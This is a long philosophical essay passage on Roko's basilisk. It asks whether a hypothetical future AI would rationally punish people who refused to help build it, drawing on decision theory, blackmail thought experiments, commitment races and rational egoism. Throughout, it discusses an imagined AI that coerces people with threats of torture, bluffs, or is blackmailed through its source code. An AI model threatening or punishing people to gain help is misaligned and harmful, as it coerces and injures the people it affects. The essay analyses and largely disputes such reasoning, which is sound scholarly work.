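In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up part of his earlier view and proposed that it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. He still thought you should drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Levy disagrees in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, arguing that a good reason to intend to drink the toxin is not a reason to drink it.

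A failed threat does not pass Gauthier's test. In his example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane that both need. One proposes to stop doing his part, and the other threatens to let the lane decay if he does. If he stops anyway and she carries out the threat, she has no usable lane. If she had never made the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers to losing it. Since she can see this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat.

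Gauthier allows an exception for threats made as part of a policy. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on a particular occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. But he excludes threats so disastrous to carry out that a single failure to deter would outweigh everything the policy could gain.

This exception seems to favour the AI. In the table, punishing a refuser lowers its payoff by 1 and gaining a helper raises it by 100, so one frightened helper could make up for almost a hundred punishments. Punishing also wouldn't be a disaster for the AI, as nuclear retaliation would be for a country. But the policy of punishing gains the AI only those helpers who were responding to it. Someone who helps because of a story she read decades before the AI existed would have helped whatever the AI turned out to be like. If all its helpers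 are like her, the AI already has all the help that fear could bring it, and each punishment only lowers its payoff. Punishing is worthwhile only if what people do now somehow depends on what the AI will really do later.

### How a later agent could seem to influence an earlier one

The example of Alice and Bob, the program whose code she has read, is meant to supply this dependence. Before Alice decides whether to leave the money, she works out what Bob will do if he finds none. His response depends on how he makes decisions, as LessWrong's article on the basilisk explains. If he is a causal reasoner, he will conclude that her choice is in the past and that hurting her would waste resources. Alice can predict this, so she keeps her money.

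If Bob uses a logical decision theory, he reasons that Alice made her choice by running his decision procedure in her head, so it must have given her the same answer it gives him. She would have kept the money if she foresaw that he would let her off, and probably paid if she foresaw punishment, so he does better with a procedure that punishes. He can't make an exception when he finds the money missing, because she would have foreseen that too. If she always predicts him correctly and would rather pay than suffer, he never has to punish anyone.

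This is Newcomb's problem with the AI as the player and the person as the predictor. It also avoids Selten's objection, because Bob chooses a whole policy instead of deciding separately at each point in the game.

The figures in the table show how good the prediction has to be. Let *a* be the chance that a person helps if the AI really would punish refusers, and *b* the chance that she helps if it really would spare them. An AI that punishes gets 1,000*a* + 899(1 − *a*) on average, and an AI that spares gets 1,000*b* + 900(1 − *b*). Punishing is therefore the better policy only if

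100(*a* − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

If *a* is 10%, punishing is worthwhile only if *b* is below 9.1%. That gap is less than one percentage point, so an AI that loses little by punishing doesn't need a perfect predictor. An AI that minds hurting people needs a much better one. If it lost 100 instead of 1 with each punishment, punishing could be worthwhile only if *a* were above 50%.

But when *a* equals *b*, punishing is never worthwhile for the AI, however few resources it takes. The two are equal for someone who knows the AI only from the story. Her fear would be the same whether the real AI was going to punish refusers or spare them, because she has no information about the real AI.

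### Yudkowsky's statement of 2014

Yudkowsky made a similar objection in a 2014 Reddit statement, which LessWrong's article quotes at length. He began with the obvious obstacle that an AI carrying out the threat would spend resources for no gain. He did not think this settled the matter, because most theories that recommend cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, including his own timeless decision theory, also cast doubt on this simple reply to Roko.

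His argument relied on people's lack of knowledge. Under his theory, even agents who are trying to cooperate can't do so unless they know certain things about each other. As far as he could tell, "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

He added that an AI that thought it could influence people this way would much prefer to have them believe in the punishment without having to punish anyone. A player in the prisoner's dilemma is similarly tempted to win the other's trust and then defect. Only someone with very detailed knowledge of the AI could rule out a bluff. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would go to such lengths to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

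The nation in Kavka's example had to intend to carry out its threat because spies might discover a bluff. The AI can bluff without that risk, because nobody can spy on a machine that does not exist. A person who realises this should expect a bluff, so the threat gives her no reason to help build the AI.

Yudkowsky said there were further obstacles that he would not describe, in case someone found a way round the ones he had given. Nobody can assess these undisclosed arguments, so they add little. The argument about knowledge is stronger because it doesn't depend on his decision theory being right. According to LessWrong's article, nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail, but no such theory has been completely worked out.

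*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later post on the forum, describes an apparent consensus there that acausal extortion doesn't work on people, and finds the reasons for it inconclusive. The most promising way to repair the argument is to drop the assumption that the person must know the AI's source code. If every sufficiently intelligent AI would settle on the same policy for the same general reasons, a person could predict that policy by following those reasons correctly, without knowing anything about a particular machine. Then *a* could be slightly larger than *b*, which would be enough to give the AI a reason to punish when punishing takes few resources.

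She would have to reason correctly, though, about questions on which experts disagree. Gauthier took ten years to change his mind about whether a rational agent carries out a failed threat, and Kavka and Lewis had never agreed with him. If a person's conclusion depends more on which of these philosophers she has read than on the correct answer, it is weak evidence of what the AI will do. The general reasons might also lead every such AI to spare refusers, in which case a correct prediction would relieve her fear. These points don't prove that *a* and *b* are exactly equal for every human being, but someone who assigns a high value to *r* on acausal grounds is claiming a skill at prediction that nobody has demonstrated.

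### Other motives for punishing

The AI might punish refusers for reasons that have nothing to do with making people help.

**Retribution.** An AI that wanted refusers to suffer, as an end in itself, would need no further reason to punish them. Kavka's vengeful agent is like this, and it can easily intend to carry out its threats. In the table, punishing would be the AI's better choice if it valued revenge at more than 1. Lewis thought that vengefulness in people is inseparable from loyalty to those they love, so he would not despise it. A machine's vengefulness would have to come from somewhere else. Very few goals include revenge on people who did nothing to help build the AI. For an AI without such a goal, punishing only takes resources away from whatever it does want.

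**Reputation.** Lewis notes that the paradox of deterrence disappears when retaliation serves some real end, for example when a country has staked its reputation on retaliating. The AI might punish refusers so that other agents would take its later threats seriously. Selten showed that this reasoning can fail. He imagined a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of 20 towns. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it has no reason to fight a costly price war. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town would deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Selten himself found the conclusion hard to believe, and it depends on everyone being certain that the chain cares only about profit. If there is even a little doubt about that, fighting in the early towns can be worthwhile.

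The AI has less reason than the chain store to punish for the sake of its reputation. It never threatened the refusers, so punishing them would not show that it keeps its word. Other powerful agents might conclude that it was dangerous and unite against it. In Roko's scenario, the AI is the only power in the world, so it has no rivals for a reputation to influence.

**A goal that its makers built in.** Engineers could design an AI to punish refusers even if it gained nothing by doing so. This is Kavka's machine that retaliates automatically. It avoids the problem of timing because the makers are alive at the same time as the people they want to frighten. They could announce the design, show it to sceptics and then ask for help. Such a threat could be credible, and *r* could be high.

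However, once the AI is ready to run, its makers have all the help they are going to get, so they too would gain nothing by leaving the punishment in. They would also risk being punished themselves if the AI misjudged who had helped enough. A helper who joined only out of fear has an even stronger reason to remove the punishment, since an AI that doesn't punish refusers is no danger to her. She might still leave it in if she expected the other builders to restore it and count her as a refuser.

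## Whether refusing every such threat is the better policy

Even if the threat is credible, perhaps because the AI's makers built it to punish refusers, it may still be better to be the kind of person who refuses. A threatener who can predict people gains nothing by threatening someone who will never give in. A person who gives in avoids one punishment, but her willingness to give in also gives others a reason to threaten her.

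Yudkowsky gave this advice in his angry 2010 reply to Roko, which LessWrong's article reproduces. He saw an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He admitted that nobody had proved this formally. He also told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. That advice comes too late for anyone who already has, though they can still decide not to respond.

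### A blackmailer who chooses her victims

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that, if run, sends the victim a letter and then publishes the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

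A causal reasoner who gets the letter pays, and so does someone who follows evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever act would be the best news about how things will turn out. The program is already running, so both are choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program because she can foresee that they will pay. Before she ran it, both victims would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

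*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that someone who follows functional decision theory chooses an output for her decision function instead of a physical act. If her output on seeing the letter is "pay", the blackmailer will have predicted that and sent the letter, and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer will have left her alone. So she refuses, and would do so even with the letter in her hand.

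A fallible blackmailer will sometimes mistake a refuser for a payer. If payers always get a letter, a policy of paying costs $1,000, and one of refusing costs, on average, $1,000,000 times the chance of that mistake.

| Chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer | Average cost of "pay" | Average cost of "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $100 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
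| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $100,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares say their agent refuses when the chance of error is 0.09%. They add that she would pay if it were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110. On their payoffs, paying and refusing cost the same at 0.1%.

Refusing every threat is the better policy only if the predictor's error rate is below the demand divided by the harm, so a worse threat calls for a more accurate predictor. This standard can be much more demanding than the one in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor who is right 99 times in 100 is easily accurate enough to make one-boxing the more profitable policy. If a blackmailer is equally accurate and threatens a harm 1,000 times as large as the demand, the expected loss from refusing is ten times the loss from giving in.

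In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer's risk of losing money protects people who would refuse to pay. She gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so she should run the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. If she knew her predictions were poor, she would leave everyone alone. An AI that loses almost nothing by punishing people has much less reason to be careful.

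### When the blackmailer has the victim's source code

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a problem called Counterfactual Blackmail, in which the victim is an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of the AI's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. After he deploys the virus, the AI has a day to stop it by sending him $100 million. He is very cautious and will deploy it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

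Once the virus is in place, a causal reasoner pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But if its designers had used causal decision theory beforehand to choose which kind of AI to build, they would have chosen one that refuses. The theory's recommendation therefore depends on when it is applied. As a first remedy, Soares and Fallenstein propose that the agent choose a policy, which assigns an act to every observation it might make, and then follow that policy whatever it observes.

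Soares and Fallenstein devised the Retro Blackmail problem to show that a causal reasoner would not always rewrite its own code so that it refuses, though doing so would let it refuse without any new theory. The AI gets a chance to rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. He has a copy of its original code and uses it to predict whether the AI will take that chance.

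A causal reasoner treats the choice made by the researcher's copy as independent of its own. If the copy would choose the rewrite, the researcher won't strike, so the AI doesn't need it. If the copy would not, the virus is coming and the AI will want to be free to pay. The rewrite gains it nothing in either case, so the AI stays as it is. The researcher foresees this and collects $100 million. An AI that was certain its copy would avoid the rewrite would even pay up to $49 million to avoid it too, since a commitment to refuse would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million.

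An AI that chooses a policy can still have this problem if it treats the copy as independent. It also has to reason as if it were choosing the output of the algorithm that it and the copy both run. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to do that.

An AI that follows evidential decision theory also falls for a trick called Evidential Blackmail. The AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay if he demanded $100 million. He sends the demand only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. His message explains all this. Once the AI has received the message, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so it pays.

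Paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Before the researcher acts, an AI disposed to pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, with $99.6 million from payments and $0.6 million from the scandal. An AI disposed to refuse has an expected loss of only the $0.6 million. Causal decision theory correctly recommends refusing here. But each theory has a weakness that anyone who knows an agent's code can exploit, which is why Soares and Fallenstein want a different one.

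### Paying once the threat has arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer who predicts people extremely well, but not perfectly, demands a single payment of $1. You are certain never to face anything similar again, so you have no reputation to protect. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. He accepts that people who refuse may rarely get such demands, but you have already received one, so you can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

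Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also disputes the claim that refusers do better. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. Refusers come out ahead only if one also counts how seldom they receive it. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count how seldom the demand comes. He also accepts that even purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory. But he denies that this makes it rational to refuse when the demand comes.

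MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) turns the complaint into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that if you know for certain what each option will bring you, you should choose the best one. In his example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your choices again.

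Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box even though you will burn. This is because if your decision procedure output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left that box empty, and you would have saved $100.

The decision theorist Abram Demski defended this result under MacAskill's post. He judges a policy by the probabilities that held before the predictor acted. By that standard, always taking the left box saves $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning, so it is the better policy unless burning is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. MacAskill had already objected to this standard with an example. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He argued that you should obviously choose hummus, whatever your earlier probabilities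 favoured. Demski answered that the best policy by those probabilities was always to eat whichever sandwich you turned out to like.

His answer works for sandwiches because nobody's prediction of your choice affected what you tasted. It is less convincing to someone looking at a bomb, who knows she is in the one case where the policy kills her.

Even so, the two sides are closer than they sound. MacAskill suggests judging acts and dispositions separately, so that a causal theorist can say that paying is the right act and that a person who refuses has the right disposition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) similarly proposes that we stop calling refusal the rational act and treat it as keeping a promise to one's past self to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who could bind herself in advance to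 refuse a perfect blackmailer should do so.

This agreement covers most of the case of the punishing AI. Schwarz's and MacAskill's examples both need a victim who already knows that the threat is under way and can still escape by complying. Nobody is in that position with the punishing AI, because once it exists it is too late to help create it. A person has to choose her policy before then. A causal theorist can also approve of her refusing if the AI will later find out what sort of person she was and spare her because of it.

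Another of MacAskill's objections is harder to answer. A predictor may know nothing about how a person reasons, only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats this as a statistical pattern, so it gives the same advice as causal decision theory. An AI with little information about people long dead would have to judge them by such patterns. A person's private resolve to refuse would then not affect how the AI treated them.

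Schwarz also points out that someone might deliberately punish whoever follows functional decision theory. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) gives the example of a government that tortures the theory's supporters. A reader replied that one can invent such a world for any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had already limited their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the case at hand, although they could not define fairness exactly. The reader's reply is reasonable in a comparison of theories, but it doesn't help someone who fears a real AI, because that AI might not be fair and might single out people who refused on principle.

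### Threateners who commit first

In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer adapts to her victim. Suppose she instead commits to running the program on everyone, whatever she predicts, and the victim knows it. The victim now does better to pay, even though the payoffs are the same as before, because the blackmailer's policy is fixed and the victim has to adapt to it. One equilibrium is for the blackmailer to threaten and the victim to pay, and another is for the blackmailer to leave people alone and the victim to refuse if threatened.

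Both sides therefore want to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Kokotajlo describes agents who care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards, since they will threaten anyone likely to give in and will give in to any threat they believe. Committing first here means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, even if the other committed earlier. This pushes agents to commit while they still know very little, so both drivers can end up throwing out their steering wheels.

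Work from 2025 has not settled who wins commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post of April 2025, argued that an agent can resist acausal influence simply by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument and then claimed only that the method might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the ability to commit generally strengthens an agent that uses it carefully. But others can exploit an agent that has committed to cooperating, and agents can use commitments to make threats as well as resist them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites an earlier result that agents able to simulate one another can cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle,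 but that simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

In Roko's story, the order of events favours the refuser because she decides before the AI can commit itself to punishing her. Its commitment can sway her only if she imagines it and obeys. But deciding first helps her only if the AI takes account of how she would have responded to a threat. An AI that punishes every refuser, whatever their reasons, is in effect irrevocably committed, so a policy of refusing can't change what it does.

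### Telling a threat from an offer

Yudkowsky advised refusing blackmail and accepting trades, so a person who follows his advice must be able to tell them apart. The amounts at stake aren't enough to distinguish them. In the puzzle Parfit's Hitchhiker, someone is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who is nearly perfect at predicting people will take him to the city only if the driver expects to receive $1,000 on arrival. Like the victim of Mechanical Blackmail, the hitchhiker risks losing something worth far more than $1,000 if he isn't the kind of person who pays. But a policy of refusing would lead the driver to leave the hitchhiker in the desert, where he would die.

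The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the proposal with a baseline. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick called a proposal a threat if it makes the consequences of not complying worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes the consequences of complying better. The driver makes an offer because the hitchhiker would die without him, while the blackmailer makes a threat because the secret would stay hidden without her.

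"Expected" can mean either what one would predict or what morality requires, and Nozick saw that these can differ. In his example, an owner who beats his slave every day says he will not do so tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave would predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes this a threat. Later writers, notably Alan Wertheimer, relied on the moral baseline alone.

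The punishing AI can exploit the predictive baseline to get help by making people expect the worst of it. If it would harm nobody except to recruit helpers, then punishing refusers is a threat. But if its nature is to torment everyone, and it makes an exception for those who helped to build it, then the expected course of events is torment for all. Sparing helpers is then an offer, which people following the advice would accept. In both cases, helpers are spared and refusers are tormented.

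By the moral baseline, both versions are threats, since nobody deserves torture for declining to build a machine. The baseline is less useful for milder proposals. Suppose a benevolent AI creates enormous wealth and gives its helpers twice as much as everyone else. This is a threat if everyone has a claim to an equal share, because refusers would lose part of theirs. Otherwise, it is payment for the helpers' work.

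A third test suits the policy argument better. It counts a proposal as a threat if someone who refuses would end up worse off than someone the proposer knew would never respond. The blackmailer would leave an unresponsive victim alone, so her proposal is a threat. The driver would leave a hitchhiker in the desert whether he was unresponsive or refused, so the driver's proposal is an offer. An AI that punishes purely out of a desire for revenge would hurt unresponsive people too, so by this test it makes no threat, and no policy of refusal could stop it. But the test depends on the proposer's motives, and people have little evidence about those when the proposer is a machine that may never exist.

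Disagreements about where the line falls can be disastrous between agents who enforce it. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each committed themselves to punishing bullies. Both consider it bullying to demand more than a fair bargain allows, but they use slightly different formulas for what is fair. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. The popular version of the basilisk is not a borderline case, though, since hardly anyone would call "help me or I will torture you" a reasonable request.

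### What refusal can do for a selfish person

In the selfish calculation, a refuser's expected loss is *prH*, and a helper's is *c* if helpers are safe. The policy argument gives a reason to expect a low *r*, the chance that the AI punishes a refuser once it exists. An AI that punishes only to influence people gains nothing by punishing someone whom no threat would have moved. For such a person, *r* should fall to the chance that the AI wrongly judges that a threat would have moved her, and refusing is the better policy if that chance is below *c*/(*pH*).

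With *c* at 100 and *p* at one in 100, as before, the AI may be wrong about her at most 1% of the time if the harm is 1 million, 0.01% if it is 100 million, and one time in a million if it is 10 billion. So a purely selfish person can have reason to refuse a credible threat, but the reason gets weaker as the threat gets worse. These limits are also hard to meet when judging a human being from the outside. The AI could easily find out that she refused, but it would also have to work out why. A policy of punishment might have moved someone who would have helped if she had taken the threat more seriously. She looks just like someone who would have refused in any case, and she may not know herself which of the two she is.

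She also can't make sure of it by deciding to. Kokotajlo observes that people can't make lifelong commitments at will, whereas an AI could simply alter its code. He once resolved always to follow the policy that would have looked best in advance, and he is now glad that he couldn't really bind himself. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* is more hopeful. It points out that people tell themselves in the evening to get up early and then do it, though it calls whether anyone could keep such a resolution when her life is at stake "an empirical question". Getting up early is weak evidence about facing a bomb. It is more like refusing to help the AI, which takes no heroism on the day and saves her *c*, though she has to withstand fear, possibly for many years.

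Schwarz describes another reason to refuse, one that needs no new decision theory. A proud victim would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Similarly, someone who would hate herself for working on a torturer's behalf can count that against helping. If it is as bad for her as a loss of 900, helping leaves her worse off by 1,000 instead of 100, and the AI can be wrong about her ten times as often before refusing becomes the worse policy.

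None of this protects her from an AI that doesn't distinguish between refusers. On the earlier figures, the AI gains 100 from each person whom fear turns into a helper and loses 1 for each refuser it punishes. If people's fear depended on what the AI was going to do, punishing every refuser would be worthwhile for it even if only 1% of people gave in. It would punish the other 99%, however firm they were, to keep up a policy that worked on the 1%. Her safety would then depend on how many other people refuse.

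## Whether only selfish reasoning is rational

So far, other refusers have mattered only because their conduct affects one person's safety. Under premise 4, a rational agent minimises harm to herself, so they can't matter to her in any other way. Many readers accept this premise without argument, probably because it is easy to confuse with two other claims about reason and self-interest.

### Three claims that sound alike

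According to the instrumental theory of rationality, a rational person pursues her aims well, whatever they are. Psychological egoism is the claim that people are always ultimately motivated by their own benefit. Premise 4 depends on rational egoism, the claim that an act is rational only if it is best for the agent.

Rational egoism conflicts with the instrumental theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) treats the conflict as a major problem for egoists. On the instrumental theory, someone who cares more about strangers than about her own safety may have most reason to make a sacrifice that will never benefit her, while on rational egoism she never does. The two theories agree only about people whose aims are all selfish, so anyone who thinks rationality means pursuing one's aims well also needs psychological egoism to reach premise 4.

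Psychological egoism has trouble explaining why a soldier would throw himself on a grenade to save others. A defender can suggest that he dreaded years of guilt, but she has no reason to think this is true of every such soldier. She can also argue that he was serving his own interest because he did what he most wanted to do. But that makes egoism trivially true of every intentional act, and it would make him exactly as selfish as a soldier who pushes somebody else onto the grenade. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the example of people who sacrificed their lives for posthumous fame without imagining that they would enjoy it.

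Kavka proposed a weaker claim, predominant egoism, on which people rarely act unselfishly, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and others gain a great deal, or when the gain goes to friends, family or favourite causes. This is plausible, but it allows exceptions, and refusing to help the AI might be one of them. Even if people always sought their own pleasure, Sidgwick thought, it would not necessarily follow that they ought to.

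### What consistency requires

The theory of expected utility may seem to support premise 4, because it describes a rational agent as maximising her own utility. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when such a description fits. It fits anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
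- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the gambles are otherwise alike.

None of these conditions concerns who benefits or suffers. Suppose Ann measures how bad an outcome is by adding her own loss to half of any loss a stranger suffers. She would give up 40 to spare the stranger a certain loss of 100, which counts as 50 for her. She would also give up 40 to remove a 90% chance of that loss, which counts as 45, but not to remove a 70% chance, which counts as 35. Her preferences meet all four conditions because she ranks gambles by the average of a single number, and any such ranking meets them. By contrast, a completely selfish man who prefers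 tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea fails the second condition.

The conditions don't require altruism either. They allow Ann to give a stranger's losses the same weight as her own, half the weight or none.

In *Rational fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected to defining a person's interests so that whatever she chooses must serve them. He thought this egoism by definition led to an arbitrarily narrow idea of rationality. Sen wrote that someone who has a single ranking of outcomes, and never distinguishes what he wants from what is good for him or what he ought to do, may make perfectly consistent choices but "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in a blog post, *Amartya Sen’s commitments*, 2012).

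Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture makes you better off. Your concern is commitment if you feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Peacock (2019) points out in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy* that sympathy fits the orthodox theory of rational choice more easily than commitment does. An economist can count a person's sick feeling as a loss to her welfare, whereas commitment can lead her to choose what she knows is worse for her.

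Sen suggested that people rank their own preference rankings, to make room for moral judgement. Someone might act on a selfish ranking while judging that it would be better to act on one that gives strangers some weight. A rational egoist can accept that people have commitments but hold that acting on them is irrational. Sen's argument therefore shows that egoism does not follow from the definition of rational choice, so egoists must defend it as a separate claim.

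### The case for rational egoism

Thomas Hobbes presented the egoist's challenge through a character he called the Foole in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). The Foole argues that everyone has to look after his own survival and contentment, so no one has reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would serve him better, especially when the gain would put him beyond other people's power.

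Hobbes answered that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Someone who breaks his agreements can stay in an alliance only if the other members misjudge him, and he can't reasonably rely on that. If he gets away with it, he was lucky, and his choice was still unreasonable. Hobbes thus accepted the Foole's standard, since he argued that cheating is bad for the cheat, and never that the victim's loss is itself a reason to keep an agreement.

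His answer gives refusers little protection. They can shun a helper while the AI is still only a plan, which gives her a reason not to help. But if the AI is built and spares her, they will have no power over her, as in the Foole's favourite case. Hobbes's rejection of breaking faith to win happiness after death is more useful to them. He argued that people have no natural knowledge of what happens after death and believe only what others tell them. Someone who endangers other people now for fear of what a machine may do after she dies has equally little evidence.

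Sidgwick made the most careful case for egoism. Utilitarians have to explain why a person should give up her own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. Sidgwick thought that no argument could move an egoist who claims only that her own happiness is her ultimate end. If she adds that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, she must admit that anyone else's equal happiness is just as good, but she doesn't have to add this. Sidgwick considered the difference between one individual and another real and fundamental. Each of us is concerned with the quality of our own existence in a way that we aren't with anyone else's, and he did not see how to prove that this is irrelevant to what it is rational to do.

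Yet Sidgwick was as sure as he was of any axiom in arithmetic that it is reasonable to do what he believed would produce the most happiness for everyone. The two principles contradict each other whenever doing one's duty leaves one worse off overall, a problem known as the dualism of practical reason. A God who rewarded duty and punished its neglect would solve it, because promoting everyone's happiness would then always be in one's own interest. Sidgwick found nothing in his moral intuitions to assure him that such a God existed.

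Roko's original AI would partly bring self-interest into line with duty by giving people a selfish reason to be generous. The AI in the popular version instead spares people for doing something that endangers others, so it can make self-interest conflict with duty where the two previously agreed.

Sidgwick's view therefore supports only half of premise 4. Someone who helps the AI out of fear follows one rational principle and violates another. So does someone who refuses out of concern for others, at real risk to herself. He thought that in such conflicts reason "would cease to be a motive on either side", and non-rational impulses would determine what the person does.

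### Objections and the egoist's replies

Rational egoists think that people's only reasons for acting come from their own interest. On their view, the fact that a drowning child will die does not by itself give a passer-by any reason to save her. The philosopher A. C. Ewing found this hard to believe, since most people think they have other reasons too, and he asked egoists to explain why those people are wrong. An egoist can reply that Ewing is assuming what he needs to prove.

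Egoism also looks arbitrary. Someone who thought that we should all promote the welfare of blue-eyed people would have to explain what is special about blue eyes. In *Egoism and altruism*, Kraut (1998) holds that no fact about oneself justifies leaving other people out of one's ultimate end. Egoists answer that when someone gives the reason "because it will make me better off", people seldom ask why that matters. Egoists could also point out that people prefer their own welfare, but this reply supports the instrumental theory better than egoism, since some people have other preferences.

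Kraut describes a different form of egoism, which flourished in the ancient world and held that a person's good consists largely or entirely in acting virtuously. An egoist of that kind could refuse to help a torturer because she thinks refusing is in her own interest. Premise 4 leads to helping only if self-interest is understood more narrowly, so that avoiding pain matters more to her than being good.

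Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls rational egoism the Self-interest Theory. In the version that *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (2010) quotes, it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. But someone who never does this may fare badly, because others won't make agreements with a person who breaks them whenever she would benefit. It may therefore be in her interest to become trustworthy, even though she will sometimes keep an agreement when breaking it would be better for her. In that case, she best achieves the theory's aim by no longer following it, and Parfit calls such a theory indirectly self-defeating. According to the encyclopedia article *Derek Parfit*, he did not think this refuted the theory. The theory is still right about which character would serve her best.

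Gauthier built a moral theory on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else, whereas a straightforward maximiser always takes whatever pays most at the time. Suppose a population is half one kind and half the other, and its members meet in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. If two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time, and mistake a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one 20% of the time, they average $4.50 and straightforward maximisers average $2.40. If both figures are 50%, constrained maximisers can't tell the two kinds apart, and they average $3 while straightforward maximisers average $4.50.

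The constrained maximiser is still an egoist, because she adopts her disposition for her own benefit. She would join other refusers if their cooperation made her safer and she could tell who was sincere, but she gives no weight to people whose conduct can't affect her. An egoist could also reply that seeming trustworthy is usually enough, and that someone who sincerely adopts the disposition may have to make a sacrifice and get nothing in return. Gauthier therefore shows that premise 4 is compatible with refusing, but gives no reason to reject the premise.

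**Parfit on persons and times.** Parfit's other objection is to the theory itself. An egoist thinks it matters who receives a benefit but not when. On her view, she ought to pay into a pension even if she has no desire now for a comfortable old age. If she defends this by saying that only the amount of good counts, a moralist can ask why it should then matter who gets it. If she says that reasons depend on whose desires are at stake, someone who cares only about the present can ask why they shouldn't also depend on when the desires occur. Sidgwick had already noted that one can ask an egoist why she should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater future one.

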